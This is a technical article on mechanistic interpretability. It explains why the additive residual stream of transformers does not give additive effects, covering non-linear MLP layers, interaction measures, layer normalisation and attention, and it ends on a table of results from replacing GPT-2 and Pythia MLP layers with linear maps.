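# Non-linear MLP layers and the limits of additive and linear accounts of transformers

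## What is the residual stream, and in what sense is it a sum?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that might come next. For each position in the text, the network keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes updates from these vectors and adds them to the vectors. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream.

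Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand, relies heavily on this addition. Since the last vector is a sum with one term for each part of the network, researchers can try to measure how much each part contributed to a prediction by inspecting its term. This is difficult because the parts are not independent. What an early layer adds becomes input to every later layer, and the later layers' outputs are not proportional to their inputs.

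### From text to scores

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix $W_E$ supplies one vector for each token, and GPT-2 adds another vector that marks the token's position. The sum, $x_i^0$, is the starting value of the residual stream at position $i$. In GPT-2 small, it is a vector of 768 numbers.

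The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, twelve in GPT-2 small, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations of one block. The version here shows the normalisation step, LN, explicitly and omits constant bias vectors.

The attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and these are the only parts of the network that move information between positions. In block $l$, head $h$ adds to position $i$ the vector

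$$a_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{l,h}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j^{l-1})$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much the head takes from each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it carries over. To compute the weights, the head multiplies the normalised vector at $i$ by one matrix to get a "query" and the vector at each $j$ by another to get a "key". It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight.

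The stream after the attention layer is $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h a_i^{l,h}$. The MLP layer then works on each position separately:

$$m_i^l = W_{\mathrm{out}}^l\; g\!\left(W_{\mathrm{in}}^l\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l})\right), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + m_i^l$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ are matrices, and $g$ is a non-linear activation function applied to each number separately. The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. GPT-2 uses the GeLU function, which multiplies a number $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero. In between, the function curves. GeLU(1) is about 0.84 and GeLU(2) is about 1.95, so doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output.

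Layer normalisation, the LN in these equations, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Many newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which contains a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_t$ with the normalised stream is that token's logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

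### One term per component

No block overwrites the stream. Substituting the equations of each block into those of the next therefore gives, at the position $n$ where the prediction comes out,

$$x_n^L = x_n^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_n^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_n^l$$

For GPT-2 small, which has twelve blocks of twelve heads, the sum has 157 vectors: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Each MLP output can be split further into a sum over neurons, where each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed output vector. A component is anything that adds a vector to the stream, from a whole MLP layer down to a single neuron. An additive decomposition expresses the stream, or a quantity computed from it, as a sum over components.

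A dot product distributes over a sum, so the decomposition carries over to the logits. Leaving the last normalisation aside for a moment,

$$u_t \cdot x_n^L = u_t \cdot x_n^0 + \sum_{l,h} u_t \cdot a_n^{l,h} + \sum_l u_t \cdot m_n^l$$

Replacing $u_t$ with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ decomposes the logit difference, which is the score of the right token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. This difference is convenient because it equals the log of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding to estimate its effect on the prediction is called direct logit attribution.

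The last normalisation complicates this split a little. Subtracting the mean and rescaling each entry are linear operations that analysts can fold into $W_U$, but dividing by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. Analysts usually fix $\sigma$ at the value it took on the given prompt, which makes the split exact again, but only for that run. Changing one term changes $\sigma$, and therefore every other term's contribution.

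A larger limitation is that the sum does not show how much a component causally affects the logits. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) writes the logits as $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $a$ is one head's output and $R$ stands for all the computation that comes after it. The term $W_U a$ is the head's direct effect, the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later component. The total effect is how much the logits change when we alter $a$ and let every later component recompute, so it also includes the change in $W_U R(a)$. The residual sum does not limit the size of that change.

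*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on this sum. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector, so any two layers are implicitly connected, however far apart they are. If an earlier MLP layer writes through $W_{\mathrm{out}}^1$ and a later one reads through $W_{\mathrm{in}}^2$, the product $W_{\mathrm{in}}^2 W_{\mathrm{out}}^1$ shows how strongly each neuron in the earlier layer drives the input of each neuron in the later one. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They depend only on the model's parameters (again setting normalisation aside), so a researcher can compute them without running the model.

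A researcher cannot recover the separate outputs from the sum alone, because many different sets of outputs add up to the same vector. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times more neurons have written to the stream than it has dimensions. To get the separate terms, the researcher has to record them as the model produces them.

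### Path expansion

Elhage and colleagues pushed the decomposition further in a stripped-down model with a single attention layer, no MLP layer, no biases and no normalisation. Let $t_j$ be a column of zeros with a single 1 marking the token at position $j$, so that the stream starts as $W_E t_j$. Insert the attention layer, apply the unembedding and multiply out:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \left( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \right) t_j$$

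Each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the output scores. The term $W_U W_E$ is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It can only relate the current token to the next, so it captures word-pair statistics such as "Obama" following "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head, and its matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for each vocabulary token, showing how attention to one token changes the score of another. With 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the understanding this gives to what someone gets from looking at the weights of a giant linear regression.

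The attention weights $A_{ij}^h$ depend on the tokens through a softmax, so the formula is linear in the tokens only when those weights are held fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe fixing them as running the model twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with the recorded patterns forced into place. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

Separating where a head attends from what it carries also explains some errors. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its attention weight depends on "keep" and the current word ("in" or "at"), while the table entry depends on "keep" and the candidate next word. The head's effect is the product of the two, so it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in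 the heads of their small models.

Multiplying out two attention layers with fixed attention patterns gives four kinds of path: the direct path, paths through a first-layer head, paths through a second-layer head, and paths through both. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the paths through both layers contributed little to performance. The first layer mattered more by changing where second-layer heads attended. The clearest case was the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and so predicts that a sequence will repeat. It can find that position only because a head in the earlier layer has copied information about each token one place forward. An expansion of the logits with fixed attention patterns takes the patterns produced by this interaction as given.

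### Why the expansion stops at MLP layers

*A Mathematical Framework* mostly studies models without MLP layers and calls this omission "a major weakness of our work". MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLP layers, so one can understand less than the remaining third of the model by studying attention alone.

Elhage and colleagues write that, because of the GeLU, "we can't linearize through MLP layers as we did attention layers". In an attention head, all the non-linearity is in the attention weights, one number for each pair of positions. Once those are fixed, the rest is a matrix product that we can multiply out. An MLP layer applies its non-linear function $g$ at every neuron, on the path from input to output. If the input to $g$ is a sum $p + q$, we generally can't divide $g(p+q)$ into a part that belongs to $p$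 and a part that belongs to $q$.

The linear algebra still works before and after the GeLU. In a one-layer model, the input to each neuron before the GeLU expands into paths exactly as the logits did, with $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ in place of $W_U$. This expansion shows which tokens raise or lower that input, and through which head. After the GeLU, the product $W_U W_{\mathrm{out}}$ gives the effect of each neuron's activation on the logits, and for the last MLP layer of any network this effect is linear apart from the final normalisation. But an analyst can't join the two halves without knowing what each neuron responds to, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding neurons they could interpret. The problem compounds in deeper models because each MLP layer feeds the next.

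### Three claims that share the word "linear"

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", meaning that components read from it and write to it through linear maps. The phrase is accurate in that sense, but other writers have drawn stronger conclusions from it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note hosted at Columbia University, concludes that the stream is not linear with respect to anything of much use to researchers. Researchers make at least three separate claims about the stream's linearity.

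One claim is that components update the residual stream by addition. This is true by construction in the standard architecture, so no experiment could overturn it. It is also a weak claim, because any function $f$ can be written as $x + (f(x) - x)$. The additive form alone doesn't limit how complicated the added term may be.

Later states of the residual stream do not depend linearly on earlier ones. If they did, doubling the stream before a layer would double the stream after it. But layer normalisation divides a vector by its own standard deviation, so the layer receives the same normalised input as before and adds the same output. Since that output has not doubled, neither has the stream after the layer. The softmax and the GeLU are also non-linear.

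The linear representation hypothesis, by contrast, is an empirical claim. It holds that a model stores features (the properties of the input that it represents and uses) as directions in the stream, with the length along a direction giving the feature's strength. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers some. They argue that either can be tested only relative to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. Neither version follows from additive updates. For example, a network that adds each layer's output to the stream could still represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

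Even the claim that is true by construction now needs the qualifier "standard". Several recent models replace plain addition with what their designers call hyper-connections. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes several parallel streams, stacked in a matrix $X_l$, with the update

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

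where $F_l$ is the layer and the matrices $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ depend on the input. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a modified form of the same design. Unrolling the recursion still gives a sum with one term per layer, but every later mixing matrix $B$ multiplies each term, and those matrices vary from prompt to prompt. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts this with the ordinary stream, in which every output enters with a fixed coefficient of one, and also describes a variant that weights earlier outputs by their content.

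In practice the departure from plain addition may be smaller than the equation allows. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) measured how far the learned mixing matrices of a 43-layer model lie from the identity matrix, which would carry each stream forward unmixed. The average deviation was 0.046 over the first 22 layers and 0.009 over the rest, so the later half comes close to plain addition within each stream. Even so, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. This does not affect the experiments on GPT-2 small, whose updates are ordinary additions to a single stream.

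### A running example: who gets the drink?

The sentence about Mary and John comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that has become a standard test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built IOI prompts from 15 templates. Each prompt mentions two names and then repeats one of them as the giver, and the correct next token is the other name. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the wrong name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably on a stricter test than ranking one name above the other.

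Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
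| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pass on that signal and so steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
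| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the name movers' work when an experimenter disables them |

Wang and colleagues tested the account by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value. They used the component's average output over similar prompts with unrelated names. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

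An additive account explains only part of how even a tiny model solves this task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model on a symbolic version with six names, using one attention layer, no MLP layers and no normalisation. With one head, the model split its probability about evenly between the two names in the prompt. With two heads, it solved the task perfectly, and the residual sum roughly shows how. The first head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second's mostly along the right name minus the wrong one, so adding them largely cancels the wrong name. But which name is the right one is determined outside the sum, by the second head's attention, which goes through a softmax and favours different positions depending on the order of the names.

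GPT-2 small also has twelve MLP layers. Every head in the table reads a stream that at least one MLP layer has added to, except 0.1 and 0.10, which are in the first block and read the embeddings directly. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place in their main experiments and reported on them separately in an appendix. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the other eleven changed it little, but ablating all eleven together took it from 3.56 to −1.1, so that "John" had the higher logit on average.

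## Why does a sum of outputs not give a sum of effects?

The outputs of a transformer's components add up exactly, but their effects on the prediction may not, because every later component applies a non-linear function to the sum of the earlier outputs. This may be why eleven MLP layers can together determine whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John", even though ablating any one of them has little effect.

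Suppose two earlier components output vectors $u$ and $v$, and an MLP layer takes $u + v$ as input. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) points out that without an activation function, the layer's two matrices would merge into one, leaving an affine map $Ax + b$, a matrix product plus a constant. We could then attribute $Au$ to the first component, $Av$ to the second, and $b$ to neither.

With a GeLU between the two matrices, the MLP's output generally can't be divided into separate contributions from each input. Suppose $u$ and $v$ each add 1 to a neuron whose input is otherwise 0. Together they give an activation of GeLU(2), about 1.95. Each alone would give GeLU(1), about 0.84, and twice that is 1.68. The remaining 0.27 appears only when both inputs are present, and the arithmetic gives no basis for assigning it to either one.

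### An AND network and an OR network

Two tiny networks show the problem more starkly. They use the ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone. Let $u$ and $v$ now be single numbers, each 1 if an earlier component has written its signal and 0 if it has not. As Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, one ReLU neuron is enough to compute a logical AND:

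$$\mathrm{AND}(u,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$$

The neuron stays at zero unless both signals arrive. Adding a second neuron gives a logical OR:

$$\mathrm{OR}(u,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$$

Here the first neuron counts the signals, and the second takes one off when the count reaches two.

| $u$ | $v$ | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
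| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks have the form of an MLP layer, and both output 1 when the two signals are present. How much of that 1 is due to $u$?

An additive answer would need functions $s(u)$ and $t(v)$, for the first and second components' shares, with $f(u,v) = s(u) + t(v)$ in every row of the table. Then $f(1,1) + f(0,0)$ would have to equal $f(1,0) + f(0,1)$, since both equal $s(0) + s(1) + t(0) + t(1)$. But the two sides are 1 and 0 for AND, and 1 and 2 for OR, so no choice of $s$ and $t$ works for either function.

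*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives an even simpler case: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ is not a sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$. This is true over all real inputs, but it would be easy to miss on the four rows above, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$ equals $u+v$. The function departs from a sum only when the inputs cross the kink at zero. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the output is 0, while the separate outputs are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. Whether two inputs interact therefore depends on the values an experimenter compares as well as on the function.

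### Measuring the interaction

The failed equation also provides a measure. The interaction between $u$ and $v$ is

$$I = f(u,v) - f(u,0) - f(0,v) + f(0,0)$$

Grouping the terms as $[f(u,v) - f(0,v)] - [f(u,0) - f(0,0)]$ shows that $I$ is the effect of $u$ when $v$ is present, minus its effect when $v$ is absent. For the AND network, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$, because each signal has an effect only when the other is present. For the OR network, $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, because either signal is enough to produce the output and adding the other has no further effect.

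The last term, $f(0,0)$, is there so that constants cancel. An affine map $Ax + b$ fails the naive test $f(u+v) = f(u) + f(v)$, because the right-hand side counts $b$ twice, but its interaction is zero, as it should be. Solving for $f(u,v)$ then splits any output into a baseline, two separate effects and the interaction:

$$f(u,v) = f(0,0) + [f(u,0) - f(0,0)] + [f(0,v) - f(0,0)] + I$$

With both signals present, the AND network's output splits as $0 + 0 + 0 + 1$, so all of it is interaction. The OR network's output splits as $0 + 1 + 1 - 1$.

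Tsang and colleagues describe the same quantity geometrically. The four input combinations are the corners of a rectangle, and the outputs are heights above them. The interaction is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four heights, and its size measures how far they are from lying on a plane. The measure is still commonly used. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) applies it to whole trained networks, with a reference value in place of zero, and averages its absolute value over many inputs. Without the absolute value, AND-like behaviour on some inputs could cancel OR-like behaviour on others.

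In a transformer, each layer takes in a sum of far more than two terms. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, for example, receives a sum of 156 vectors, which form 12,090 pairs, and larger groups can interact in ways that don't appear in any pair. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), a group of inputs can interact only if every smaller group within it does too, so a search for interactions can start with pairs.

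### The link to curvature

Dividing $I$ by the sizes of the two changes gives, for small changes, the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial u\, \partial v$. For a smooth function and changes of any size, the relation is exact in integral form:

$$I = \int_0^u \!\! \int_0^v \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s\, \partial t}(s,t)\; dt\, ds$$

A neuron applies its activation function $g$ to the sum of its inputs, so $f(u,v) = g(u+v)$ for two inputs $u$ and $v$. The mixed derivative is then $g''$, the curvature of $g$. Where the graph of $g$ bends upwards, two positive inputs have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Where it bends downwards, the combined effect is smaller, and where it is straight, the effects add.

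The second derivative of the GeLU at $z$ is $(2 - z^2)\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It is positive between about −1.41 and 1.41, negative beyond that range, and very close to zero far from the origin. The same two inputs can therefore interact differently depending on what else feeds the neuron. Two inputs of 1 have an interaction of +0.27 if the neuron starts from 0. If other components have already raised its input to 2, the interaction is GeLU(4) − 2 GeLU(3) + GeLU(2), or about −0.04. If they have raised it to 10, the interaction is practically zero. A ReLU has curvature only at its kink. In the AND network, the kink lies along the line $u + v = 1$, which cuts the square of possible inputs in half.

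Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a version for whole vectors in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Take one component and compare two prompts. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that reaches the same point of the stream without passing through the component. If the rest of the model is smooth, the interaction between the two changes is

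$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, averaged over the region between the four combinations. The interaction vanishes if either change is zero, or if the later layers respond additively to the two changes. It is small when both changes are small, even if the later layers are strongly curved.

Curvature matters only where the two changes meet. Say $u$ adds $p_k$ to the input of neuron $k$ in an MLP layer, $v$ adds $q_k$, and everything else adds up to $c_k$. The interaction in the layer's output is then

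$$\sum_k w_k \left[\, g(c_k + p_k + q_k) - g(c_k + p_k) - g(c_k + q_k) + g(c_k) \,\right]$$

where $w_k$ is the neuron's output vector. If either $p_k$ or $q_k$ is zero, the bracket is zero, so two components that drive entirely different neurons do not interact in this layer, although they may in a later one.

Early evidence suggests that such separation is common. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces and estimated how often two pieces strongly affect the same neurons at the same token. In the first MLP layer, most pairs scored far lower than a piece scores with itself, though a small set of pieces overlapped with nearly all the others. The second MLP layer had many more overlaps. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, and it does not show how much any overlap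 affects the model's output.

### Normalisation, attention and gates

Like MLP neurons, layer normalisation makes each component's contribution depend on the others, because the divisor $\sigma$ is computed from their sum. In a two-dimensional stream where $\sigma$ is the root mean square, if one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), $\sigma$ is about 3.54 and the first component's normalised contribution is 3/3.54, or 0.85. Without the second component, that contribution rises to 1.41, even though the first component's output is unchanged and the second wrote nothing in that direction.

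Elhage and colleagues treat this division as a variable reweighting of all the paths that go through a given normalisation step. This makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare, because different factors rescale them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the additive account by treating normalisation as affine "for a fixed input".

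In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much error a fixed $\sigma$ causes in the direct effects of GPT-2 small's attention heads. They computed each head's direct effect twice, once with $\sigma$ kept at its recorded value and once by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing $\sigma$. The two results differed by 49% of the average size of the effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they retrained the model to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, the difference fell to zero.

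Attention multiplies activations together. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is, up to a constant factor, $\mathrm{LN}(x_i)^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j)$, the dot product of a query and a key. A product $uv$ has an interaction of $uv$, so for inputs of 0 and 1 it behaves like the AND network. In the Mary and John example, the S-inhibition heads add something to the name movers' queries at the last token. This addition changes the score for "John" only through its dot product with the key at "John", so it has no effect unless that key contains the right content.

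The scores then pass through a softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 2 increases that position's weight to 0.88, and raising it by another 2 increases the weight only to 0.98. Two components that each add 2 to the score therefore have an interaction of −0.28, much as in the OR network. If the position starts 4 points behind instead, its weight goes from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.50, and the interaction is +0.28. The head then multiplies each weight by the vector it carries over from that position, so a component that changes the weight also interacts with one that changes the vector.

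The normalisation factors and attention weights are single numbers. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) uses this fact to write the internal vectors of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, as a sum of a few terms. The non-linear computations outside the MLP layers reduce to scalar corrections, and the MLP term remains the main "black box".

Many newer models, Llama 3 among them, use gated MLP layers, which combine an activation function with a product. The common SwiGLU design computes

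$$W_{\mathrm{out}}\left( \mathrm{Swish}(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x \right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish is a smooth curve much like the GeLU. One projection of the stream thus scales the other. A component that writes only to directions that $W_1$ reads can change how much of another component's signal gets through $W_2$.

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) examines what happens without the Swish. The resulting bilinear layer is still non-linear, since doubling its input quadruples its output, but it expands exactly:

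$$W_1(u+v) \odot W_2(u+v) = W_1u \odot W_2u + W_1v \odot W_2v + \left( W_1u \odot W_2v + W_1v \odot W_2u \right)$$

The bracketed term is the interaction between $u$ and $v$. It still can't be attributed to either one alone, but an analyst can read it directly from the weights. However many components feed the layer, they interact only in pairs.

Sharkey calls the standard MLP layer "non-decomposable" by comparison. We can always write a neuron's activation as its input $z$ times a factor $g(z)/z$, which makes the layer look like a matrix with rescaled rows. But the only general way to find the factor is to compute $g(z)$ first, so writing the activation this way doesn't explain that computation.

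### Linear with respect to what?

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that the residual stream is linear only in the outputs that the attention and MLP layers have added. If those outputs are the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$, the stream at a later layer is $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

Hewitt then asks what this formula predicts about an intervention. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$, a common way to try to steer a model's behaviour. Every layer after $q$ now receives a different input and produces a different output, so all the later columns of $\mathcal{H}$ change. The stream's value at a later layer is therefore not, in general, $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or even $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$ plus some simple function of $v$, as it might be if the stream were linear in a useful sense.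 The new stream is still a sum of columns, but the researcher can't predict the new columns from the old ones.

Hewitt also argues that this kind of linearity doesn't depend on residual connections, so if it makes transformers "deeply linear", it makes every other neural network deeply linear too. In an ordinary feed-forward network, each layer replaces the previous layer's vector instead of adding to it, but the network's state is still a linear combination of all the layers' outputs so far, with a coefficient of one for the latest and zero for the rest.

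This is a sound objection to inferring from the architecture that a method will work. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes high-level behaviour in the intended way, and suggests that residual connections may make such functions easier to learn, but regards this as an empirical finding that has to be shown for each method. However, the comparison with ordinary networks leaves out one difference. An early layer's output has no direct effect on the prediction in the feed-forward network, because its coefficient in the final state is zero, whereas in a transformer that coefficient is one. An early head's output therefore reaches the unembedding unchanged, apart from the final normalisation, and it makes sense to ask what it does there.

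Hewitt objects further that a layer does not become linear by starting with a linear map, nor by ending with one. That is true of the layer as a whole, but the linear steps on either side of the activation function still support exact statements. The input to neuron $k$, before the activation function, is

$$z_k = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c \tilde{w}_k \cdot c \;+\; \tilde{b}_k$$

where $c$ runs over all the vectors in the stream, and $\tilde{w}_k$ and $\tilde{b}_k$ combine the neuron's weights and bias with the linear parts of the normalisation. For a given run, this says exactly how much each earlier component pushed the neuron up or down. On the output side, the activations of the last MLP layer still affect the logits linearly, up to the final normalisation.

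When both signals are present in the AND network, the input to its neuron is $1 + 1 - 1$, and an analyst can split it exactly: $u$ supplies 1, $v$ supplies 1 and the bias subtracts 1. If the neuron is in the last MLP layer, the analyst can also say exactly how its activation affects each logit. But the analyst cannot multiply $u$'s contribution to the input by the activation's effect on a logit to get $u$'s effect on that logit, because the activation does not split into separate contributions from $u$, $v$ and the bias.

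### A mistaken expansion

It is tempting to carry on regardless and multiply out the whole network. Let $A$ be an attention layer and $M$ the MLP layer after it, both as functions of the stream. The block first turns $x$ into $x + A(x)$ and then adds $M$ of the result. Written as a composition, it is $(\mathrm{Id} + M) \circ (\mathrm{Id} + A)$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves its input unchanged. This looks like a product of brackets, which ordinary algebra would expand into four paths:

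$$x + A(x) + M(x) + M(A(x))$$

What the block actually computes is

$$x + A(x) + M\big(x + A(x)\big)$$

The true MLP output equals the sum of the path outputs only if $M(x + A(x)) = M(x) + M(A(x))$, and MLP layers lack this property. Suppose $M$ is the AND network, the incoming stream supplies $u = 1$, and the attention layer adds $v = 1$. The true MLP output is 1, but the path through the MLP layer alone and the path through attention and then the MLP layer each give 0. With the OR network, the true output is again 1, but the two paths add up to 2. The difference between the true output and the sum is the interaction (plus a correction for $M(0)$ if it is nonzero), which belongs to neither path.

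The errors accumulate with depth, because each split at an MLP layer drops another interaction. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so the false expansion would have $2^{24}$, or almost 17 million, terms. Path expansion avoids this problem in an attention-only model with fixed attention weights, because linear maps distribute over sums. In a full transformer, the paths still show which components can influence which others. An experimenter can also interrupt one path and measure the effect, but the effects of interrupting paths separately need not add up to the effect of interrupting them all at once.

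## How far from linear are the MLP layers of trained models?

A non-linear MLP layer can still behave almost linearly on the inputs it receives. The GeLU bends mainly near zero, so if most neurons' pre-activations each stayed on one side of the bend on ordinary text, the effects of separate changes to the layer's input would nearly add up, and an additive account would be a good approximation.

Researchers usually test this by fitting the best linear map to a layer. Write the layer as

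$$M(x) = Ax + b + \rho(x)$$

where $A$ and $b$ minimise the squared error over a sample of text, and $\rho(x)$ is the error that remains. The affine part has no interaction, so any interaction between two inputs to the layer comes from $\rho$. If $\rho$ were tiny for all four input combinations (both inputs, either one alone, neither), the layer would be additive for practical purposes. A good fit on ordinary text doesn't quite establish that, because removing a component's output can produce an input that ordinary text never does.

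### A score of 0.99

The widely noticed paper *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) compared the residual stream before and after each block in models such as GPT-2, Llama and OPT. It found that a linear map of the earlier stream could explain about 99% of the variation in the later one.

Much of that score comes from the residual connection. If a block adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream, predicting no change already captures about 99% of the next state, whatever the block computed. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that the blocks do add short vectors, and that the score drops markedly once they subtract the earlier stream. They also found a few tokens with far larger errors than the rest in some layers of OPT-1.3B.

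Trained models can also be written as exactly linear maps, but only for one input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 by holding their non-linear factors at the values they take on a given input. Each new input needs a new map, so this is not evidence that the models respond linearly when the input changes.

A more direct test is to fit the MLP layer's own output. *How to Dissect a Muppet* did this for BERT in 2022 and concluded that the model does not simply bypass its activation functions.

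### Replacing one layer at a time

The broadest recent test is Peter Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, which covers six GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each MLP layer, Balogh recorded inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted a linear map by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. He then replaced the layer with this map, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured perplexity on other text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

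| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 29% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 32% (layer 2) |
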